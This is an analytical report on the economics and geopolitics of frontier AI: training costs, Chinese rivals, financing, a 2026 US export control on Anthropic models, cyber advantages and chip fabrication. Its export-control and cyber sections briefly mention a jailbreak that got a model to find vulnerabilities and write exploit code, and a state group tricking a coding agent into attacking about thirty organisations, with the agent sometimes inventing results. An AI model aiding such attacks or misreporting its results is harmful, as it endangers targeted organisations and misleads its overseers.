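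These sellers took business from the model's own developer, but cheap models can hurt Anthropic or OpenAI only if they are good enough to replace theirs. Price comparisons often pair models of unequal ability. Digital Applied, a marketing firm, says Chinese models cost a third to a tenth as much per token as American frontier models. CAISI found a much smaller difference when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar capability. On tasks that both could solve, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the test. DeepSeek charged less for output ($3.48 per million tokens against $4.50) but more for new input ($1.74 against $0.75). Much of the apparent Chinese discount therefore reflects being some months behind the frontier, and American developers offer the same discount on their own smaller models.

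Chinese developers' market share also depends on how it is measured. Chinese open models accounted for nearly 30% of usage in a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (Shah, 2025). Digital Applied put Chinese companies' share of OpenRouter traffic at over 45% in the second quarter of 2026. OpenRouter users can switch models easily and probably care more than most about price, and the figures exclude ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions. Chinese developers' share of revenue is much smaller. But Fortune (2026) reports that American start-ups and Fortune 500 companies have begun using Chinese models to control their AI spending.

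### A break-even example

All the figures in this example are illustrative. If a training programme costs F, each dollar of sales leaves a margin m to pay for it, and the lead lasts L months, the developer needs extra revenue of

F / (m × L) per month.

A $5 billion programme with a 50% margin needs $10 billion of extra revenue. Over a seven-month lead, that is $1.4 billion a month. If the lead halves, it is $2.9 billion. Price competition can do the same damage by reducing the margin:

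| Lead | Extra revenue needed at a 50% margin | At a 25% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | $1.4 billion a month | $2.9 billion a month |
| 3.5 months | $2.9 billion a month | $5.7 billion a month |

"Extra" means beyond what the developer would have earned without the new model. For a company with existing customers, this includes the revenue it would have lost by letting its models fall behind. Anthropic's revenue was about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. With a seven-month lead, it could justify the programme if stopping would have cost it a quarter of that revenue. With a 3.5-month lead, the loss would have to be half. Both losses are plausible because its customers can switch to a better model. If the lead were 3.5 months and the margin 25%, however, stopping would have to cost Anthropic all of its revenue to justify the programme.

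The example also assumes that the extra revenue stops when a rival catches up. If the developer kept half of it for another seven months, it would need only about $950 million a month during the lead. But the next programme will cost more. At 3.5 times the price, the developer would need $5 billion a month over a seven-month lead, so one that breaks even this year must find much more revenue next year.

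### Do customers keep paying for the best model?

So far, revenue has grown quickly despite cheaper rivals. Anthropic's revenue was fourteen times higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while its compute spending grew about fourfold a year. In the last quarter of 2025 it brought in 67 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, and by the second quarter of 2026 it brought in more than two dollars. This suggests that a lead of a few months still has commercial value.

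OpenAI's results are less reassuring. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that its revenue grew by about 50% between the second and third quarters, but its operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Including pay in shares, the third-quarter loss was about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million for Anthropic. Landymore adds that in October OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Its forecast for 2027 therefore deserves some caution.

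The revenue gap between the two countries suggests that buyers pay a premium for better models, but quality explains only part of it. American businesses are also more willing than Chinese ones to pay for software, according to KrASIA's *China's Z.ai reaches USD 1 billion in ARR after 15-fold growth*. Anthropic's third quarter is more direct evidence, because its customers stayed the same while its models' standing against rivals changed. Its revenue growth slowed from about 150% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others, though complaints about data retention and a seasonal dip may have contributed.

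If this is right, customers notice quality and respond within a quarter. That rewards whichever company is ahead but makes every company's income precarious. This risk matters less for the United States as a whole, since much of the revenue Anthropic missed probably went to OpenAI, and either company's revenue can pay for an American frontier model.

### Contracts and products

Long contracts with customers could keep revenue coming in after a developer loses its lead, but most of Anthropic's long-term commitments are payments it has to make. It has signed seven infrastructure agreements worth $630 billion, of which $441 billion (70%) is non-cancellable. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the non-cancellable part equals more than six years of sales. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave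 at any time.

Products also tie customers to a developer, though less formally. A company that has built its software and working habits around one developer's tools has to test and adapt both before it can switch. The number of businesses spending more than $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 by the time it filed its prospectus, but most of these large customers are too new to show how many would stay through a year in which a rival's model was better.

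### How investors and large companies cover the gap

Anthropic has obtained chips that it could not have bought outright. Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a deal in which Anthropic agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips for five years. A company created for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, a supplier that profits from the sale, covers most of the remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

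Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the $24 billion of debt that Broadcom guarantees, but wanted 8.5% on the riskier $4.5 billion that it doesn't. Only part of the difference comes from the guarantee, because the guaranteed lenders also get repaid first. Other investors lent about $15 billion for data centres, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent. Investors arranged much of this financing before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026, and Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

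That conclusion depends on revenue continuing to grow. If demand for AI fell sharply, lenders would face three problems at once: Anthropic would find it harder to pay, the chips would lose resale value, and the guarantors would be losing sales of their own.

Google and Meta can also fund AI from their advertising businesses, which don't depend on having the best model, but even they are running short of spare cash. Epoch AI calculated in June that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026. Moody's, the credit rating agency, also expects American companies' investment to match or slightly exceed their cash from operations, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail U.S. Peers* (2026). Five large American technology companies raised a net $163 billion of debt in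 the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. These companies can carry AI losses for some time, but they increasingly have to borrow to do it.

If OpenAI had to cut back, Anthropic and Google could keep the United States at the frontier. The country would face a greater financial danger if investors lost confidence in AI as a whole, because that would raise the cost of capital for every developer at once.

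### Can China's developers pay?

Chinese developers' leading models may cost about a tenth as much to train, according to *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026). But these developers also have much less income. At a 25% margin, close to Z.ai's, a company needs $2 billion of extra revenue to cover a $500 million programme. Over seven months that is about $290 million a month, nearly twice Z.ai's total revenue of $150 million. Even over a full year it is $167 million a month. These figures are again illustrative, but they suggest that a tenfold saving on training doesn't make the frontier more affordable for a company with a thirty-sixth of Anthropic's revenue.

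The cheaper rivals have low margins partly because they charge little and few of their users pay. In the first nine months of 2025, about 6% of the people using MiniMax's apps paid for them, and the apps had a gross margin of under 5%. DeepSeek has an estimated margin of 70 to 80% on access to its V4 models, but other companies collect most of what people spend on its models. Moonshot is trying to collect more of the revenue from its Kimi K3 model. The model's licence requires companies that sell access to it and earn over $20 million a year to sign a commercial agreement, and Moonshot has reportedly sought up to 30% of cloud companies' revenue from the model. It is unclear whether courts would enforce such a licence, because the law on copyright in model weights is unsettled.

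Investors have filled the gap, giving Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026. The 2026 total is several times the four companies' combined annual revenue, but a third of what Anthropic raised in its share sale alone. Investors valued Moonshot at 50 times its annualised revenue and DeepSeek at 163 times, compared with 21 for Anthropic, so Chinese developers' funding depends even more on expected growth. Some of that growth has arrived, with Z.ai's annualised revenue rising from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August.

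Alibaba and ByteDance can earn money from AI through cloud services and advertising, so they don't need to profit from the models themselves. But Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had negative free cash flow of 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, down from positive 170 billion a year earlier. China's large technology companies are therefore under the same financial pressure as America's, and they have smaller businesses to fund their spending.

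### When could a state pay instead?

A government could reasonably fund a developer that can't cover its costs if the country gains more from the model than the developer can earn from it. *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that China's open models allow its factories, logistics networks and robot makers to adopt AI cheaply. Those industries may gain even when Z.ai or DeepSeek earns nothing from them. There is a similar case for funding military and intelligence uses in any country, because their value doesn't appear in a developer's sales.

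Chinese state funds and related institutions already provide about 25% of direct investment in the country's AI industry in 2026, according to 凤凰网. In chips and servers, state-backed investors provide 47% and banks, most of them state-owned, another 14%. State money is thus most important in hardware, where China is furthest behind. The state could also cover training fairly cheaply. Four programmes at $500 million each would cost $2 billion, less than 2% of what Chinese companies are investing in AI infrastructure this year. Matching American developers' compute would cost far more, and money alone can't buy chips that export controls keep out of China.

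In the United States the bill would be much larger. To sustain OpenAI's 2026 rate of spending, the government would have to provide about $45 billion a year if customers kept paying the rest. If revenue disappeared, the bill could approach $80 billion, less whatever OpenAI saved by serving fewer people. A government that wanted only to train models for its own use could avoid most of the cost of serving the public, but it would give up the income and feedback from customers.

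A guarantee would cost less at first. A government could promise to cover a developer's debts, as Broadcom has done for up to $29 billion, and pay nothing unless the developer defaulted. But defaults would be most likely in a general downturn, when the government might have to pay for several developers at once.

State support is better suited to getting a developer through a funding crisis than to permanently replacing its revenue. If costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a $5 billion training programme would cost $17.5 billion after one year, $61 billion after two and $214 billion after three. Permanent support would become realistic only if that growth slowed, or if the government accepted a model some way behind the frontier. A country without a frontier developer would have to pay the full cost from the start, with no revenue from existing customers to offset it, and its first gigawatt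 data centre alone would cost $38 billion.

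## Is a frontier model worth more to a country than a chip factory?

A government with billions to spend on AI could support a developer of frontier models, support a factory that makes the chips such developers need, or help its businesses and public services use existing models. A frontier model gives a state more immediate power, especially in cyber operations, but rivals usually match it within months. A leading-edge chip factory, which uses the most advanced commercial production process, is much harder to match, but its host country shares control over the chips with the countries that design them and build the machinery that makes them.

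### How the two assets compare

| | Frontier model | Leading-edge chip factory |
|---|---|---|
| What a state can do with it | Find and exploit software flaws, support military operations, speed up research | Supply the chips that train and run models, as well as those in phones and servers |
| How long the advantage lasts | Four to eight months, judging by lags in 2026 | Years |
| How a rival can match it | Train a similar model, distil it or steal the weights | Obtain the machines, suppliers and experienced staff |
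| Leverage over others | The state can cut users off within hours, but they can switch to the next-best model | The state can slow every developer that needs new chips, but installed chips keep working |
| Dependence on the other asset | Needs more chips every year | Needs customers, but not a frontier developer at home |

A model is easier to copy than a chip factory because its weights are a file. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on one hard drive. A spy who stole a closed model's weights would have the whole model, but copying a chip factory from stolen plans would still require the machines and people who know how to run them.

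Frontier developers depend on advanced chip factories more than those factories depend on having a frontier developer in the same country. Taiwan has the most advanced chip factories but no frontier developer, which is possible because TSMC can sell to developers anywhere. American developers need factories like TSMC's, wherever those factories are.

### What a state gains from a frontier model

The strongest case for models comes from cyber operations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic said that a preview of Mythos had independently found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. A state with such a model can repair its own systems or break into others. Anthropic engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends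 mixed signals* (2026).

There is less public evidence about other military uses. The Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank, says AI use has been confirmed in at least two US military operations, in Venezuela and Iran. This shows that armed forces use AI, but not that they needed the newest model.

A government may also struggle to use a model that a domestic company owns. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation no American company had received before, and the two were still in court in July. On 5 June a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their products. Meanwhile, another part of the US government was reportedly relying on Anthropic's best model.

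Faster research is a more speculative benefit. Ynetnews' *US move to restrict Anthropic models turns AI race into geopolitical test* quotes a researcher who said that in a day and a half with a new Anthropic model, she made progress that would otherwise have taken much longer. Rhodium Group reports that frontier laboratories are starting to use their models to speed up development of the next ones.

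If the leader alone had this help, a short lead could grow. For example, if the help raised the growth of the leader's effective compute from 12-fold to 20-fold a year while the follower's stayed at 12-fold, the follower would eventually fall about two more months behind each year. But a follower six months behind will have a similar research assistant six months later, so its progress should speed up too, if it has enough chips to run the extra experiments.

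### The directive of June 2026

Another argument for owning models is the power to refuse access to them, which the US government used in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use its models for cyber defence.

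Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what led to the government's order. Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with compute.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a dispute over how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

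On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

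Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but disagreed that one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It added that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new frontier releases.

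Over the next two weeks, Anthropic and the government reviewed the evidence. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Despite these findings, it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

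In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. All the partners were American. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

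Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong users. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. The Commerce Department can restrict access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In July the department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

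### Whether access to a model is an export

This was the first time the United States had used export controls on access to an AI model. The legal basis is weaker than it is for chips because chips physically cross a border, whereas someone who uses a closed model receives only its answers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that, under US rules, exporting technology means releasing something that reveals how it works, such as source code. By that standard, a chatbot's reply hardly counts as an export. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the US House passed a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that House members doubted the department already had that power.

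The government could reply that a rival can learn from a model's answers through distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because export rules allow companies to release the finished version of a program to foreigners in the United States, even though an expert could laboriously work out parts of the source code from it. Rozenshtein thinks the order is legally plausible but that Congress should set standards and a process for such decisions. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

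### How other governments and companies reacted

Foreign governments objected to the order but still wanted the models. The EU received an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, then lost it days later. A European Commission spokesperson said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said Europe was an economic opportunity, "not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026).

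The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) said the United States was now treating language models as strategic assets, and compared the shutdown to Adobe's suspension of its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order. The council wanted Europe to build its own frontier research capability, and warned that hosting American services in French data centres would not stop Washington from having them switched off.

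On 1 July the Commission said it looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and that it could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. This suggests that withholding a model gives limited leverage, because the other country loses only the difference between that model and the best one it can still get. If the United States restricted every American model at once, that difference would be larger, but Chinese open-weight models would still limit it.

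The episode also doesn't show that refusal wins concessions. In late June, while the restrictions were in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains and critical minerals. Axios reports no link between the two, and the Commission insisted that its laws were not negotiable. The Commerce Department had presented the order as a security measure, not as a way to bargain with allies.

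Using the power to refuse access may also weaken it, because customers look for alternatives. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank, said AI users would now expect the government to see future OpenAI and Google models as security risks too, and might fear losing access to them (Axios, *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as a model anyone could run anywhere (*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, 2026). Japan's Sakana AI promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free from export control risk.

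Graylin and Rosenwasser say these releases were a response to the order, but it can explain only their timing and marketing, because Z.ai could not have trained a frontier-class model overnight. They also exaggerate when they say the order locked out most engineers at American laboratories. Up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, but many of them may be citizens or lawful residents, whom the order did not cover.

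### The case for chip factories

The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted eighteen days. American controls on advanced chips have been in place since October 2022, and China still can't make comparable chips in large quantities. According to a report apparently from the House Select Committee on China, China's weakness in chipmaking equipment leaves it with inferior chips and less capable models, and dependent on foreign cloud compute.

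Chip factories are also harder to replace than models. When Fable 5 disappeared, its users could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 the same day. If TSMC stopped production, its customers could not get similar chips elsewhere in comparable quantities. A developer that had planned to quadruple its compute over the next year, about as fast as Anthropic's spending has grown, would end the year with a quarter of what it had planned. Huawei and SMIC could keep producing chips, but far fewer.

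China seems to value a domestic chip industry more than slightly better models now. After Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, although it was better than the domestic chips available to them. Beijing was willing to slow its developers to create demand for Chinese chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China doesn't put reaching human-level AI quickly above every other goal. It may also reflect a fear that the United States would cut off the supply later.

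A country can have the factories without controlling who gets the chips. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but the US government decides whether Nvidia may sell them to China. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, notes that the United States has also worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Several countries therefore share the power to withhold chips, and any of them that controls an essential step in the supply chain can obstruct the others.

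The larger weakness in the argument for factories is that an advantage in chips has produced only a modest advantage in models. The United States has far more compute than China, yet Chinese models have usually been only months behind. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) acknowledges that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute but notes that they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong and much cheaper model. If a lead of a few months is worth little, so are chips as a way to provide it, though they would still be valuable for running models across an economy.

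### What a lead of six to nine months changes in cyber

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack on a company network as the best model from eighteen months earlier, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If models improved at a constant percentage rate, a six-month lead meant completing about 1.8 times as many steps, and a nine-month lead about 2.4 times. A full attempt cost about £65, so a state with an older model could partly compensate by making more attempts.

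Giving the older model more attempts doesn't help if it can't do an essential step at all. In July, for example, leading American models could build the most serious kind of exploit, but Kimi K3 could not. A lead of a few months can therefore be a moderate advantage in one part of an attack and a temporary monopoly in another.

For defenders, the main benefit of a lead is time to fix flaws before a rival can find them. Suppose a new model finds a set of flaws and defenders repair half of those remaining in each fixed period. The table uses illustrative repair speeds to show what share would still be unrepaired when a rival gets an equally capable model.

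| Time to repair half the remaining flaws | 4-month lead | 6-month lead | 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | 13% | 4% |
| 6 months | 63% | 50% | 35% |
| 12 months | 79% | 71% | 59% |

When repairs are slow, lengthening the lead from six months to nine reduces the share of open flaws only from 71% to 59%, whereas keeping the six-month lead and repairing flaws six times as fast reduces it to 13%. A lead is therefore of little use to a country whose hospitals, banks and power companies take a year to install updates. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that frontier models may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. The calculation leaves out flaws that only a later model would find, so even fast repairs don't make a country safe.

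Defenders benefit from this head start only if they can use the model. Before the June order, Anthropic had planned to extend Project Glasswing to 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. A foreign partner that lost Mythos 5 on 12 June lost about 4% of a six-month head start with each week it went without the model. It could still use Anthropic's other models, so it lost only the capabilities that Mythos 5 had and those models lacked.

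A short lead is worth more to attackers if they can use it to gain something lasting. A spy agency that breaks into a foreign network with a new model might still have access after the rival catches up. However, a state can't fully use the same software flaw for both attack and defence. If it tells the software's maker, other countries' systems get the repair too, but if it keeps the flaw secret, its own systems stay exposed.

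Rivals may also use the leader's model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, though it sometimes invented results, and the attacks succeeded in a small number of cases. China didn't need its own model for this operation, so the American lead gave the United States no exclusive advantage until Anthropic detected the misuse.

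Some analysts think the danger was exaggerated. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the June ban was irrelevant to the real problem, part of which is that much commercial software has exploitable flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and missing updates. For many countries, fixing these weaknesses would improve security more than moving from a six-month-old model to the newest one.

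### The case for adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries gain lasting power by using a new technology widely, even if others invented it. He bases this on three industrial revolutions in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding calls this wide use "diffusion", but this section uses "adoption" to avoid confusion with the spread of methods between AI developers.

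The argument applies to general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, such as electricity. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding allows that being first may matter more for something like a new drug. One of his main examples is Britain. He says in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that it industrialised faster than France and the Netherlands because iron machinery and mechanisation gradually spread through its whole economy, not because of the fast-growing cotton industry. According to a UBS summary of his book, Britain's early lead in steam power did not last, and the United States and Germany later became dominant.

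The two leading AI countries seem to have different strategies. JPMorganChase says the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a decisive strategic advantage, while China is betting on scale and on building AI into physical systems. China's government wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% penetration of the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Rhodium Group calls these targets vague and hard to measure, and says China turned to deployment partly because American controls limit its compute.

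A country could make up for having an older model if more of its firms use AI. In a simple calculation, a country's benefit from AI equals the share of its firms using AI multiplied by the value of the model they use. If 40% of the leader's firms use the newest model, and each year's models are worth 50% more than the last year's, a follower six months behind gets the same benefit when 49% of its firms use AI. A follower nine months behind needs 54%. Some countries could probably reach that share.

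If a model's value triples every year, the follower needs 69% at six months and 91% at nine, which is much less realistic. Ding's argument is therefore strongest for work that older models already do well. Rhodium Group reports that even American companies are moving routine tasks to cheap open-weight models and keeping frontier models for the most complex work.

The historical evidence is limited because three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and because AI models may help engineers design their successors, which steam engines didn't do. Even if many of a country's firms use AI, its safety in a cyberattack can also depend on whether a rival has a single capability that the country lacks.

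A country that adopts AI still depends on models and chips. A country whose firms all use a closed foreign model has more to lose if the supplier's government cuts off access. Open-weight models reduce this risk, but each additional user still needs computing power. Wider adoption therefore makes chip factories more valuable and makes it less important whose model a country uses.

### When each ranking holds

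A frontier model is worth more than a chip factory if a state can use it to do something decisive in a few months that a rival can't undo after catching up. The model must be clearly better than any substitute at that task, and the government must be able to get the developer's cooperation and act quickly. A model would also be worth more if its help with AI research made a small lead grow and followers couldn't get the same help a few months later. Neither case has clearly occurred so far, though exploit development in the spring of 2026 came close to the first.

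A chip factory is worth more than a frontier model if rivals keep matching new models within months and demand for compute keeps growing. That describes 2026 well, so the factory is worth more to any government that plans more than a year or two ahead. Its advantage also depends on staying at the leading edge and being able to import machines and materials. The advantage would shrink if better algorithms let developers stay at the frontier with older chips. A factory also takes years to build, so it can't help in a crisis that arrives before it opens.

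Adopting AI widely is worth more to a country than having a frontier model or a chip factory if a model that is six to nine months old can do most of the work its economy needs, and if it can count on access to both models and chips. These conditions are more likely to hold for manufacturing and office work than for cyber operations.

The ranking also depends on what a country already has. The United States could lose one of its leading developers and remain at the frontier. It has no comparable replacement for TSMC, so an additional leading-edge factory would probably do more for its security than an additional frontier developer. China also has several strong developers and too few advanced chips, so it too would probably gain more from a factory. A country with neither strong developers nor advanced chip factories would benefit soonest from using existing models more widely.

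## How hard has it been to rebuild chip fabrication once lost?

The United States has found it easier to attract a foreign company's advanced chip factories than to put an American company back in the lead. TSMC chose a site in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. At the end of 2026, its most advanced working process in Arizona was two generations behind its best in Taiwan. Intel has roughly caught up with the leaders technically, while Japan is trying to close a much larger gap. Germany lost its largest project before production began. China has built advanced chips without the best machines but remains years behind.

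A chip factory, or fab, prints circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, which are later cut into chips. The yield is the share of chips that work. Each new process generation, or node, fits more circuitry into the same area. Names such as "3-nanometre" identify a generation and no longer match the size of any part of the chip.

### How the United States lost the lead

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, puts the US share of world chip manufacturing capacity at 37% in 1990 and 12% in 2020. American capacity kept growing, but Asian capacity grew much faster. The figures cover all chips, including simple ones, so they don't show when the United States lost its lead in making the most advanced chips, which Intel held until the second half of the 2010s.

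American chipmakers had already fallen behind once and recovered. Japanese companies overtook them in making memory chips in the early 1980s, according to *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis* in the policy journal American Affairs. The Reagan administration negotiated limits on Japanese exports and helped to fund Sematech, a joint research programme with the industry. American chip manufacturing recovered, and the federal subsidy ended in 1997. But the country still had many companies running advanced factories, so the programme was improving an industry that still existed. The limits on Japan also helped South Korean and Taiwanese companies to enter the memory market, which most American producers then left.

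Meanwhile, design and manufacture were becoming separate businesses. Design software, much of it developed with Pentagon money, let engineers work separately from the factory. TSMC, founded in 1987, operated as a foundry, making chips only for other companies and designing none of its own. Companies such as Nvidia and Qualcomm could then sell chips without owning a factory.

As factories became more expensive, American companies that both designed and made chips gave up manufacturing or stopped pursuing the newest processes. According to American Affairs' *Solving America's Chip Manufacturing Crisis*, Motorola left the chip business in 2003, AMD sold its factories in 2008 and IBM sold its own in 2015. Both sales were to what is now GlobalFoundries, which later stopped at a 12-nanometre process. Texas Instruments turned to specialised chips that don't need the newest process. Each decision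 made sense for the company, but together they left Intel as the only American maker of leading-edge logic chips, the kind that perform calculations.

Intel then missed two large markets by turning down Apple's request for an iPhone chip and cancelling an early AI chip project. In late 2014 it was making 100 million processors a quarter. By 2023, American Affairs estimates, it was selling 190 to 230 million a year, too few to fill a single efficient leading-edge factory, which could have made about 262 million.

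Intel also fell behind technically. It had planned its 10-nanometre process for about 2016 but didn't reach volume production until 2019, a year after TSMC's comparable 7-nanometre process. In 2020 it delayed the next generation too. Intel began trying to make chips for other companies in 2013, but it attracted few customers and stopped in 2018. By 2024 it was buying about 30% of its wafers from outside suppliers such as TSMC, including those for most or all of its most advanced products.

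### Why the loss was hard to reverse

A large leading-edge factory costs $20 to 30 billion, according to American Affairs. TSMC says that costs are high at a "mini-fab", which starts about 10,000 wafers a month, and low at a "giga-fab", which starts more than 100,000. For example, if a $25 billion factory processes 100,000 wafers a month for five years, its construction cost is about $4,200 per wafer. If it runs half empty, the cost is about $8,300. A company trying to return to chipmaking therefore needs customers before it has shown that it can make their chips.

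Large factories also cope better with breakdowns. The machines that print the finest patterns use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) and cost $250 million to $400 million each. A factory with only a handful of them can lose much of its output when one stops, while a large factory can keep spares at little extra cost per wafer.

Volume improves yield as well, because every wafer gives engineers more evidence about what goes wrong. If flaws fall at random, the yield is approximately

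Y = e^(−AD),

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of serious flaws per square centimetre. The table compares a small phone chip with an AI chip about the size of Nvidia's H100:

| Flaws per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

Designers can rescue some flawed chips by switching off the damaged parts, so actual yields of large chips are higher than this. Still, a newcomer can make decent phone chips long before it can make large AI chips at a reasonable price.

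Costs also fall with experience. If each doubling of a company's total output cut its unit cost by 20%, a company with ten times its rival's total output would have slightly less than half the rival's unit cost. The leader can then charge a price at which the rival loses money and never gains the experience it needs. A government can let the rival gain that experience by covering its early losses, but it has to keep paying while the leader moves on to the next process.

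Suppliers reinforce the leader's position because they settle near their largest customers. A fab depends on them for very pure chemicals, spare parts and technicians who can repair a machine within hours. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) shows how much moving such a network might cost. A January 2026 trade deal with Taiwan provides for $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring other parts of the supply chain to the United States.

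Chipmaking know-how is hard to transfer because much of it is the judgement of experienced staff. A leading-edge wafer goes through roughly a thousand steps. If each step succeeded 99.9% of the time, only 37% of the chips would survive, but at 99.99% about 90% would. Engineers find those last improvements by adjusting machines that affect one another, and written instructions capture only part of what they learn. Intel and TSMC therefore perfect a process in one factory before they duplicate its machines and settings in others, a method Intel called "copy exactly". A company that has skipped several generations cannot use this method because it has no factory with a perfected process to copy.

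TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach high volume. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* quotes Wei as estimating that the factory alone takes two to three years to build and another two to three to reach full production. Wei has an interest in discouraging competitors, but TSMC's record in Arizona is consistent with these figures.

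### TSMC's factories in Arizona

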